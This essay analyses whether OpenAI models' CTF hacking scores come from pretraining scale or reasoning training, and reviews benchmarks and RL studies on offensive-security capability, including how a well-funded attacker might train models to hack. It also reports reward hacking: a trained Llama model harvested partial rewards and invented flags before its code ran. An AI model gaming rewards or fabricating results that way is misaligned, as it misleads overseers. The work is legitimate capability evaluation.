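*Making sense of OpenAI's models*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes two clues outsiders can use to tell base models apart. One is the knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends. Reasoning training probably doesn't change it, so models with different cutoffs very likely have different base models. The other is price, since larger models cost more to run. tmychow notes that Epoch AI also uses how fast a model produces tokens.

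A model's price is a rough guide to its size. GPT-4.5's output cost about 15 times as much as GPT-4o's, but the AI Futures Project estimates that the model was only about five times as large. Large models are disproportionately expensive to serve, and OpenAI may have added a markup to discourage use. Price is an even worse guide to o1's size. Its output cost $60 per million tokens, about six times GPT-4o's price, although the two supposedly share a base model. If OpenAI could charge six times as much for a model of the same size, o1's lower price than GPT-4.5's is weak evidence that o1 was smaller. Better evidence comes from combining the guess that o1 came from GPT-4o with the estimates of GPT-4o's compute.

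OpenAI (2025) calls o3-mini a small model, so its size does not have to be inferred from its price. Epoch AI thinks that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini each probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, which is about a twentieth of the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. *What is o3's base model?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that o3-mini has the same knowledge cutoff as GPT-4o and o1, in late 2023. The discussion is mainly about the larger o3 and does not settle which base model o3 uses.

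A small model's pretraining may also differ in content. OpenAI describes o1-mini as a smaller model "optimized for STEM [science, technology, engineering and mathematics] reasoning during pretraining", which then went through the same reinforcement learning process as o1. OpenAI hasn't said that it did something similar for o3-mini, but if it did, better-chosen pretraining data could explain part of o3-mini's lead over GPT-4.5. Such data can't be enough by itself to produce high hacking scores, since o1-mini had it and did badly on several independent hacking tests.

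The AI Futures Project also thinks that OpenAI trained its mini models partly on the output of larger ones (distillation). If so, o3-mini's hacking skill comes partly from a larger model's pretraining. o3-mini would then show that a small model can have this skill, but not that the skill can arise without a large pretraining run for some model.

The base model of o3 is the least certain. The AI Futures Project believes OpenAI built the version of o3 it announced in December 2024 on GPT-4o, and the version it released in April 2025 on the newer GPT-4.1. Epoch AI considers either base model plausible. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, so its base model is uncertain too.

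The AI Futures Project also considered whether the December version was GPT-4.5 with reasoning training, which would be the model missing from the two-by-two comparison. It judged this less likely, partly because the training would have required so much compute in so short a time. The released o3's factual knowledge also suggests that the base model wasn't GPT-4.5. OpenAI reports that o3 scored 49% on SimpleQA, close to o1's 47% and well below GPT-4.5's 62.5%.

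### Where GPT-4.5's extra pretraining showed

GPT-4.5's low hacking score is very unlikely to be the result of a failed pretraining run, given the model's other scores. Its developers did have to track down a rare software bug that was silently producing wrong results, according to Weights & Biases.

The clearest gain was in factual knowledge. GPT-4.5 scored 78% on PersonQA, compared with 55% for o1 and 28% for GPT-4o. Its hallucination rate was 19%, down from GPT-4o's 52%. The gains extended beyond recall. OpenAI reports that GPT-4.5 scored 71.4% on the science test GPQA, almost 18 points above GPT-4o.

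o1 scored nearly twice as high as GPT-4o on PersonQA, though the two probably had the same base model, so the test doesn't measure pretraining alone. The scores also vary between OpenAI's system cards. In April 2025 the company reported 47% for o1, 59% for o3 and 36% for o4-mini. GPT-4.5 scored well above all three, whichever card's figures are used. OpenAI expected o4-mini's low score, since smaller models know less about the world.

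Coding, which is closer to hacking, improved less than OpenAI had hoped. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and saw this as "a big disaster". So GPT-4.5's 2% on the professional challenges probably reflects the real ability of a model whose training run worked. The run greatly increased what the model knew, but that knowledge wasn't enough for it to complete a long exploit in OpenAI's harness.

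### What reasoning training includes

Reasoning training changes several things that matter in a CTF challenge, most obviously how readily a model notices its mistakes and tries another approach. Even o3 was unreliable at this. The security company Pattern Labs, which tested the model before release, found that it sometimes mistook a small setback for a serious failure and abandoned its whole plan.

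Tool use is a separate skill. In the launch post for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning to teach both models how and when to use tools. In such training, as Patel and AJ describe it, the model writes a special marker to request a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool, and the model continues with the result. The developer chooses problems too hard to solve without tools, penalises badly formatted requests and rewards correct ones. OpenAI's hacking harness works in much the same way, with a command line as the tool, so a model with this training would waste fewer attempts on malformed commands.

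GPT-4.5's later training had a different emphasis. OpenAI describes new techniques for improving its steerability, grasp of nuance and conversation. In the launch post, OpenAI credits the model with strong agentic planning but doesn't mention reinforcement learning on tasks with tools. A version of GPT-4.5 trained that way, but without a long chain of thought, might have done better on the professional challenges, and testing it would have shown how much of the gap was due to tools.

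OpenAI credits the improvement in o3 and o4-mini to better tool use and long rollouts, and its cyber range tests illustrate this. Earlier models didn't always properly read the partial solution code OpenAI gave them. The newer ones kept to the objective more readily and correctly ran complex commands through an encrypted connection to another machine. A model could get better at carrying out tasks in these ways without getting better at working out an exploit.

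Tool practice is a less convincing explanation of o1's lead over GPT-4.5. The government institutes that tested a pre-release o1 found that it had trouble calling tools, yet it solved three cryptography tasks that no other model solved. Its advantage on those tasks probably came from something closer to reasoning in the ordinary sense.

Reasoning models have also had extra practice at programming, because automatic tests can check code. Much CTF work is writing short scripts, so some of that practice should help. CTF challenges would also make good training tasks, since a flag is either right or wrong. In its April 2025 system card, OpenAI described the training data only in general terms and did not say whether it included security exercises. If it did, o3's scores partly reflect practice on similar tasks.

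Reasoning training can also include imitation. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on reasoning written by o3-mini before applying reinforcement learning. Epoch AI calculates that the reinforcement learning took less than 0.01% as much compute as the pretraining. It concludes that a good benchmark score is weak evidence of how much reinforcement learning a model had, and that it's unclear what should count as reasoning training.

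The hacking scores can therefore support the claim that the o-series training as a whole helps. They are weaker evidence that the reasoning training is responsible, especially for o3 and o4-mini. Each of those models solved 23 of 36 challenges in Pattern Labs' tests, although o4-mini knows far less about the world (it scored 20% on SimpleQA). The two had similar training in tool use and long rollouts, which fits OpenAI's explanation, but both also had reasoning training.

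### How much reasoning training o1 and o3 had

o3 had about ten times as much reasoning-training compute as o1. The figure comes from OpenAI's statement that it had increased training compute by another order of magnitude, and from a chart in the o3 launch video that plots scores on the AIME mathematics exam against compute. OpenAI's presenters didn't explain the horizontal axis. Epoch AI argues that it must show reasoning training alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25%. A model with so little training in total would be hopeless at AIME.

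The absolute amounts are much less certain. Epoch AI assumes that reasoning training for each o-series model took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train its base model. If o1's base model was GPT-4o, that is between 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training for DeepSeek's R1, whose benchmark scores are close to o1's, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 20% of the compute for its base model. Even at the top of the range, o1's pretraining and reasoning training together would have taken much less compute than the middle estimate for GPT-4.5.

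The tenfold increase shouldn't be credited with all of o3's 46-point gain over o1 on the professional challenges, because at least two other things changed. OpenAI says that it also increased the amount of reasoning at inference by an order of magnitude, and it added the training with tools. It may also have switched to a newer base model. OpenAI hasn't published a hacking score for a version with only one of the changes.

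### Separating better training from longer answers

Reasoning training makes a model better at using a given number of tokens and also leads it to use many more. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord tried to measure how much each effect contributes by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has reasoning training, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes was its base model.

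Claude 3.7 Sonnet can think for longer or shorter periods, so its score can be plotted against the number of tokens it writes. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line. Ord extended the line back to the number of tokens that the base model used, and compared the two models there. If b is the base model's score, t₀ the number of tokens it writes, t₁ the number the reasoning model writes at its best, and f(t) the reasoning model's score with t tokens, then

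f(t₁) − b = [f(t₀) − b] + [f(t₁) − f(t₀)]

The first bracket is the gain from training at equal length, and the second is the gain from writing more.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

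On the MATH problems, the longer answers took up to 30 times as many tokens.

Nobody has published the same analysis for hacking. If the professional CTF scores divided in the same proportions, o1's 12-point gain over GPT-4o would shrink to between one and four points at equal length, and o1 would score about 2 to 5%, hardly more than GPT-4.5. Most of o1's advantage would then come from doing more work on each challenge, so the popular reading would need rewording.

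One hacking test offers a little support for this. When Dawson and colleagues tested attacks on AI systems, o3-mini used only about a fifth more tokens than GPT-4.5 and didn't beat it. But many of those challenges depend on persuasion or knowledge of machine learning, so other explanations are at least as likely.

Ord's division of the gain between training and extra tokens depends on which is counted first, because the two effects interact. Ord says that reinforcement learning teaches a model to use long chains of thought productively, and the original GPT-4 gained little from instructions to think for longer. The division therefore doesn't imply that GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 could have earned the larger share simply by writing more. Ord in effect adds the training first and the extra tokens second. Someone who first gave a model without reinforcement learning 30 times as many tokens might see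 hardly any improvement, and would then credit nearly the whole gain to training.

Hacking raises another difficulty, which Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and “larger tasks use more compute”* explains for long tasks in general. Longer tasks take more tokens to complete. If an exploit requires 40 commands, the model has to write all 40, and a model that gives up after ten will use fewer tokens because it failed. In mathematics, nearly all the extra tokens are thinking, since the answer may be a single number. Many of the extra tokens in a CTF challenge are needed to carry out the task, so a comparison at equal length would penalise the model that kept going.

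Ord's later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, examines what happens when a developer adds more reinforcement learning to a model that already reasons. OpenAI's charts for o1 show AIME scores rising from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the reinforcement learning. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning, so a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises scores about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

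By this rule, o3's tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would have half the effect of its tenfold increase in inference. The rule comes from AIME results, and Ord found roughly the same pattern when he compared OpenAI's models on other benchmarks, including one for software repair. No one has tested it on hacking, and the AIME curves don't measure the effect of learning to operate a command line, which OpenAI gives as one reason for o3's CTF scores.

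Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's account but calls the data thin, because he read the slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord's paper does reproduce a later version of the o1 chart with relative numbers, which supports his reading of the scale. Training methods have also improved. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of the common one, though the study was done at a much smaller scale than o1.

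Epoch AI's most important point for hacking is that more reinforcement learning can enable a model to do tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of inference. GPT-4.5's near-zero score on the professional challenges could reflect such a limit. To find out, OpenAI would have to give GPT-4.5 far more tokens and attempts. If its score stayed near 2%, the model would need more training.

### Reasoning training as a multiple of pretraining

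Epoch AI has also estimated how much extra pretraining would have brought the same improvement as reasoning training. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute. It then found the point on the curve that matches the reasoning model's score and divided the compute at that point by the base model's actual compute. For o1 on GPQA Diamond, with GPT-4o as the base model, the ratio was about 9. Across GPQA, MATH and Mock AIME, Epoch AI's central estimate was 10, with a range from 1 to 100.

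GPT-4.5 probably had about nine or ten times GPT-4o's pretraining compute, so if reasoning training is worth a factor of ten in pretraining compute, o1 and GPT-4.5 should score about the same. Their GPQA scores are close, at 77% for o1 and 71% for GPT-4.5. They are also close on the two easier hacking tiers, where GPT-4.5 is slightly ahead. Only the professional tier seems to require a larger factor.

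The calculation can be applied to the hacking scores, though two GPT models are far too few for a reliable curve. If GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4o's compute and scores follow a logistic (S-shaped) curve, the high-school tier scores of 19% for GPT-4o, 53% for GPT-4.5 and 46% for o1 give a multiplier of about 7, close to Epoch AI's estimate. Under the same assumptions, their respective professional tier scores of 1%, 2% and 13% give a multiplier of almost 7,000.

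The multiplier is that large mostly because GPT-4.5 improved so little on GPT-4o. If the tier has 50 challenges and GPT-4.5 had solved three instead of one, the multiplier would be about 30. It would also change if OpenAI had run GPT-4o on the later version of the test. So we can't tell from the professional scores whether reasoning training was equivalent to 30 times the pretraining or thousands of times, although they suggest that it was equivalent to more pretraining there than on the high-school tier. A multiplier in the thousands may also describe an impossible pretraining run, since Epoch AI points out that there isn't enough text for runs many orders of magnitude larger.

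Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. Reasoning models generate more tokens, so the multiplier depends on how many they are allowed. The curve also ignores improvements in pretraining methods, and this omission could make the multiplier too low. Matching reasoning models to their base models was partly guesswork, particularly for o3. Even so, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses the tenfold figure to help explain why OpenAI put more of its effort into later stages of training.

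Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off, and concluded that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the model's gains. Ord also disputes this conclusion. Even with extended thinking off, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain that Epoch AI credits to training came from longer answers. Ord therefore compared the models at equal length.

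The benefit of reasoning varies a lot between tasks, and neither analysis shows that hacking behaves like mathematics or science in this respect. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined, including one that involves guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI suspects that reasoning helps most where a program can check the answer. This is true of CTF challenges, so a large benefit is plausible there. It is less true of real intrusions, because an attacker often can't tell whether a step has worked or whether the defender has noticed.

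## Comparisons that keep the base model fixed

Two models built on the same base model have the same size, architecture and pretraining data, unlike GPT-4.5 and the o-series models. Any real difference in their scores must come from what the developer did after pretraining, or from how long each model works on a challenge.

Let S(b, r, t) be the score of a model with base model b, later training r and t tokens of writing per task. Between GPT-4.5 and o1, all three probably differ. With a shared base model, b stays fixed:

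S(b, r₁, t₁) − S(b, r₀, t₀)

Here r₁ includes reasoning training and r₀ does not. Many recent models also let the user switch the chain of thought off, or shorten it. Comparing the two settings of one model gives a different quantity:

S(b, r₁, t₁) − S(b, r₁, t₀)

The model has had reasoning training in both settings, so only inference compute changes. A large gap between the settings is evidence that longer thinking helps this model, but it doesn't measure what reasoning training contributed.

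Because the base model b is the same throughout, neither difference measures the effect of pretraining scale. Such pairs can't support the claim that scale doesn't help, though they can test whether reasoning training does.

### Thinking switched on and off

The clearest hacking result of this kind comes from *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 real flaws in 188 open-source projects. The model receives the source code of a vulnerable program and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers it. An input counts if it crashes the version before the fix but not the one after. The median project has about 387,000 lines of code, so much of the work is searching through it. The task resembles the Nginx test more than a CTF challenge, because there is no flag to recover.

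Four models tried to reproduce a random sample of 300 flaws with thinking on and off, using the same general-purpose programming harness and a limit of 100 steps. GPT-5 gained the most, reproducing 23 flaws (7.7%) at minimal reasoning effort and 66 (22.0%) at high effort. The 95% range for that gain is roughly 9 to 20 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and the open model Qwen3-235B gained only modestly.

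GPT-5's jump is large partly because it did badly at minimal effort. At that setting, it reproduced 117 of the full set of 1,507 flaws. GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model without reasoning training, reproduced 141, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off reproduced 180. A model that has learned to work through long chains of thought may do poorly when it has to skip them. If so, the gap between the two settings is larger than the benefit of reasoning training.

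*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a more recent model, criticises how *CyberGym* scores attempts. If the developers' repair was incomplete, a correct input still crashes the repaired version and counts as a failure. Unrelated changes between the two versions can also change the result. These errors should affect both settings of a model about equally, so they should distort the gains less than the scores themselves.

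A second benchmark, *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gave each model three attempts of up to 100 actions at each of 150 CTF cryptography challenges, mostly from 2023 or later. o4-mini solved less than 35% at its default reasoning effort and 46.0% at high effort, a gain of at least 11 points. The same change raised o3's score by about 5 points, from 49.3% to 54.0%, but that is only seven challenges and could be chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 each solved less than 35%, both with and without thinking. *AICrypto* reports that more reasoning effort went with a higher score within every model family.

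A developer can also use more inference compute without lengthening the chain of thought, by allowing the model more attempts or more rounds of commands. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) tested both methods on high-school and university CTF challenges with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model without o-series-style reasoning training. Each method raised the model's score significantly, with diminishing returns. Models without reasoning training can therefore get some of the advantage of working for longer, though these results don't show how much.

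### Pairs that differ in reasoning training

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are the best-documented pair, because DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base model. Wang and colleagues tested both on cryptography challenges, and each solved less than 35% of them. On a combined score that also counts multiple-choice questions and proofs, reasoning models consistently did better than general ones. But R1 evidently did not match o3 on the challenges, so reasoning training on a strong base model was not enough to reach o3's level.

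Two other pairs may each share a base model, but this is only an outsider's guess: Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-4.1 with o3. Both pairs have scores on several hacking tests.

Two studies of CTF training tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the same harness on the same 323 challenges. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 37.2% for 3.5 Sonnet and 43.3% for 3.7 Sonnet. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, by the same researchers, again gives 37.2% for 3.5 Sonnet but only 39.0% for 3.7 Sonnet. It also reports both models' results on the 658 challenges assembled for training.

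In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and o3 on 50 cryptography challenges. They generated the challenges with a program and checked them by hand. Each model had eight attempts per challenge, with and without the ability to run Python code.

| Pair | Test | Without reasoning training | With reasoning training |
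|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet | 323 CTF challenges, pass@1 | 37.2% | 39.0% or 43.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet | 658 CTF challenges | 33.0% | 36.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet | Planted flaws in Nginx | 50% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 50 cryptography challenges with Python, pass@8 | 34% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | The same challenges without Python | 26% | 32% |
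| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 150 cryptography challenges, pass@3 | Below 35% | 49.3% |

The model with reasoning training leads in every row, but its lead varies greatly. Each of the Claude gaps could be due to chance. On the 658 challenges, for example, the newer model solved about 21 more, which is little more than one standard error. The Claude comparison also depends on whether the newer model used extended thinking, which accounted for most of its gain in Ord's analysis of mathematics and science.

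o3's lead of 58 points with Python can't be luck, but it shrinks to six points, or three challenges, when neither model can run code. A limit of 4,096 tokens per answer cut off many of o3's longer chains of thought in those runs, so the six-point gap is probably too small. Even so, o3's score rose by 60 points when it could run code, while GPT-4.1's rose by eight. That pattern fits OpenAI's statement that it taught o3 to use tools through reinforcement learning. If the two models do share a base, much of the difference between them on these challenges may come from that practice and not from better reasoning alone.

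The Instant and Thinking models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series don't necessarily share a base model, even when they share a version number. Unless OpenAI documents that they do, comparing their scores has the same weakness as comparing GPT-4.5 with o1. Comparing GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort is cleaner, but it varies only inference compute.

### Reinforcement learning on hacking tasks

A researcher who trains an open model can test it before and after training, knowing that the base model is the same in both tests. Muzsai and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, using much the same method that DeepSeek used for R1. At each of about 250 training steps, the model made eight attempts at each of four cryptography challenges and could run Python code up to four times per attempt. The whole run took about 8,000 attempts and used a single graphics processor.

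The reward was 1.0 for the correct flag, 0.5 for code that ran without errors, 0.2 for a properly formatted request to run code and 0.1 for an answer in the right format, so a model could earn 0.8 without finding the flag. In early experiments with hard challenges, the model learned to collect only the smaller rewards because it almost never found a flag, so Muzsai and colleagues trained it only on easy challenges.

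After training, the model solved 88 to 90% of new challenges of the same kind at least once in eight attempts. That is a gain of at least 53 percentage points, but the exact size is unclear because the paper's introduction gives an original score of 35%, while its tables imply 10%. The two figures probably come from different sets of challenges, since each of the 50 test challenges is worth two percentage points, which makes a score of 35% impossible.

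Pass@8 makes the change look larger than it was per attempt. During training, the share of attempts that found the flag rose from about 10% to 30%. If attempts were independent and all challenges equally hard, that increase alone would raise pass@8 from 57% to 94%. The trained model remained unreliable. Depending on the version, it succeeded in more than half of its attempts on only 14 to 24% of the challenges.

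Among other things, the model learned how to use its tools. At first it often wrote a working program, then invented a flag and ended the attempt without waiting for the program's result. The share of attempts in which its code ran without errors rose from 39% to 56%, mostly within the first 30 steps, whereas its success at finding flags improved gradually throughout.

The skill transferred only weakly. On 120 problems from picoCTF, a competition for school students, the trained versions scored between 8% and 18%, at most 11 percentage points more than the original. The harness limited these scores, because 95 of the problems come with files that the model couldn't process efficiently.

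*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes another before-and-after test on a model of the same size. The developers first fine-tuned the model on examples, then applied reinforcement learning on security, mathematics and instruction-following tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy at naming the type of weakness behind a vulnerability from 64.4% to 70.4%. An attacker needs this knowledge, but naming a weakness is much easier than exploiting it.

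### OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on CTF challenges to train a far stronger model, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They wanted to see how good at hacking a well-funded attacker could make it. They assumed a computing budget of millions of dollars and used the software that OpenAI used to train its own reasoning models.

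The training set consisted of the high-school and collegiate tiers and some challenges without a tier, 264 challenges in all. Wallace and colleagues kept the professional tier for the final test and used Cybench to decide when to stop training. The model worked in a terminal with common attack tools and could browse the web, except for sites known to carry solutions.

The training barely helped gpt-oss, whose score on the professional tier rose by less than the confidence interval. Every version of gpt-oss still scored below o3. On five simulated networks, neither model completed an attack without hints.

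This comparison isolates the effect of adding hacking practice to a model that can already reason and use a terminal. It doesn't measure the effect of reasoning training itself, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks. The added practice had close to zero effect, which makes it less likely that o3's high scores came mainly from practice at CTF challenges, if OpenAI gave it any. But 264 challenges is a small training set, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a larger and more varied one might have had a larger effect.

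Most of the remaining failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long its commands could run, wasted time on slow ones, and made mistakes in using its tools. It sometimes dropped a promising approach too early or gave up and guessed the flag. Browsing hardly mattered, since the trained model didn't try it in 74% of attempts and found useful information that way in only 4%. Refusals can't explain the result either, since the original model never refused a hacking task in these tests.

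Wallace and colleagues also tried several alternatives to reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the model on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, which did not help. They had the model propose several next commands and choose the best, which helped only slightly. No alternative added more than four points.

Allowing many more attempts would eventually raise the score. To estimate how many, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to the model's results on the professional tier:

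pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α describes how similar repeated attempts are. The attempts are independent if α is 1, but if α is 0.5, a hundred attempts are equivalent to only ten independent ones, because the model keeps making the same mistakes. According to the fitted curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75%. An attacker searching published source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

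Some general models have since been trained on hacking tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* describes reinforcement learning in which the model must trigger a specified bug in a real program. A public archive supplies tens of thousands of confirmed cases. A high hacking score from a model trained this way is weaker evidence for the value of general reasoning training.

### Training at several model sizes

Two studies trained open models of different sizes to imitate successful attempts at CTF challenges. Both have a score for every combination of model size and later training, which the comparison between GPT-4.5 and the o-series lacks. Neither used reinforcement learning, so they don't measure the effect of reasoning training.

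For *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo and colleagues started from 6,188 published solutions to CTF challenges. Most of the original challenge machines no longer existed, so they had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, simulate both a competitor who knew only the task and the competitor's computer. When simulating the computer, the model could see the solution, made up plausible output for each command, and occasionally gave a hint. They kept 9,464 of the resulting transcripts, all of which ended with the correct flag. For *CTF-Dojo*, two language models made the 486 training attempts on working challenges, so the command output was real.

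Both studies tested the resulting models on the same 323 challenges, with one attempt per challenge and up to 40 rounds of commands. Of these, 91 are at high-school level, 192 at university level and 40, from Cybench, at professional level.

| Model | Before training | After 9,464 simulated attempts | After 486 real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 13.3% | 23.2% | 18.9% |
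| Qwen3, 14 billion | 20.1% | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 10.8% | 16.8% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 14.9% | 25.7% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 23.2% | 27.9% | Not tested |

Size and training improved scores by similar amounts. Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters added 8.7 points to Qwen3 without this training, and training on simulated attempts added 9.9 points to the smallest model. The small trained model and the large untrained one solved almost the same share of the challenges. Someone who compared only those two could wrongly conclude that training mattered and size didn't, which is the same mistake as concluding this from GPT-4.5's and o1's scores.

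The fourth score helps show whether the two effects add or multiply. The large trained model should score 31.9% if they add and 38.4% if they multiply. It scored 33.4%, which is closer to the additive prediction, but the uncertainty is too large to rule out either.

The gains show no clear trend with size. Each estimated gain for Qwen3 has a standard error of about three points, so the differences between the gains from simulated attempts (9.9, 9.0 and 11.4 points) could easily be chance. With the real attempts, the largest model gained 9.9 points and the other two 5.6 each, but that difference is only about one standard error. Size may matter more for hard challenges. On the university and professional sets together, the simulated attempts helped the smallest Qwen3 solve 11 more challenges, the middle one 17 more and the largest 22 more. These counts are small, though, and the smallest model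 gained more than the others on the high-school set, where it had the most room to improve.

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, so they had already had some reasoning training. Qwen2.5 models had not, and training on the simulated attempts raised their scores by 4.6 to 10.8 points. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3, also works without a long chain of thought, yet the largest trained Qwen3 model slightly surpassed its score of 30.3%. Evidently, a model can become considerably better at CTF challenges without learning from o-series-style reasoning.

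Allowing more attempts didn't close the gap between the original model and the trained version. On the university challenges, Zhuo and colleagues found that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 2.0% with one attempt and 3.0% with two, while the trained version scored 7.7% and 9.6%. The trained version was still ahead at five attempts, the most they tried.

### Why the gains differ so much

Later training can also make a model worse at hacking. Zhuo and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen2.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned to repair software. The larger one solved 12.7% of the CTF challenges, compared with 23.2% for the model it came from. The smaller one solved none, compared with 10.8%, because it no longer followed the instructions. Training on the simulated attempts then raised their scores to 26.3% and 16.7%, almost the same as those of the Qwen2.5 versions that had skipped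 the software training. The two models had apparently lost the ability to work in the harness rather than their knowledge of security, since 9,464 examples were enough to restore that ability.

A large gain can therefore mean that the model started with a simple fault. Llama-3.1-8B invented flags before its code had run, and the software-repair models ignored instructions. A short course of training fixed both faults. gpt-oss had few such faults left, which would explain why imitating successful attempts added about ten points to Qwen3 and nothing to gpt-oss, even though gpt-oss had the stronger teacher.

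Some of o1's gain over GPT-4o on OpenAI's professional tier could have the same explanation. Reasoning training probably helps with hacking, judging by the pairs of models that share, or probably share, a base model. But the gains in those pairs range from about two points for Claude to 58 for o3, which is too wide a range to predict how the same training would have changed GPT-4.5's score.

A lack of knowledge also limits scores, as an experiment in *CTF-Dojo* shows. For each challenge, the researchers gave six models a published solution, with the flag removed, if they could find one. They had solutions for only 150 of the 658 challenges, yet the average number solved rose from 168 to 217. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 36.2% to 46.4%, a gain three times its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same challenges. A solution to the exact problem helps much more than anything a model is likely to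 remember from pretraining. But neither the training nor the base model had changed, so on many of these challenges the models could carry out an attack once they knew what it was.

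## Whether reasoning training depends on the pretrained model

Reinforcement learning may mainly make a model do reliably what its base model could already do occasionally. On this view, pretraining limits which hacking challenges a reasoning model can solve, and reasoning training lets it solve more of them in a few attempts. More pretraining would then have helped o1 too, even though o1 beat GPT-4.5 on the professional tier. Some researchers think instead that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems its base model would never solve. If they are right, a developer can add hacking skill without a stronger base model.

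### Base models with hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the problems covered mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

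In a more detailed experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and then tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the single-attempt score but slightly reduced the range of problems the model could solve at all. Overfitting may explain part of that reduction. Between steps 150 and 450, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score on new problems barely changed. The first 150 steps are therefore the fairer test, and the 256-attempt score stayed almost the same over those steps.

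The two versions also solved mostly the same problems. Of the thirty problems on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the base model had also solved.

A model given hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem might reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found that the reasoning was sound in five of the six clear cases. Lucky guesses are even less of a concern in hacking tests, because a model is very unlikely to guess a flag.

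*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But these were easy cases, since 23.5% of its individual attempts were already correct. The paper also reports that reasoning improved modestly when training continued for another 2,000 steps, so a short training run may understate what reinforcement learning can do.

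Yue and colleagues made two observations that limit what their experiment implies for the o-series. They tested single answers, and suggested that training over many rounds of interaction might produce abilities their models lacked. They also found that a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. If OpenAI trained its mini models partly this way, as the AI Futures Project suspects, o3-mini's base model did not set the limit on its hacking skill.

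### What each view predicts for the CTF scores

Under both views, o1 should beat GPT-4o, which is probably its base model, at pass@1 and at pass@12. The views differ on how well GPT-4o would do with many more attempts.

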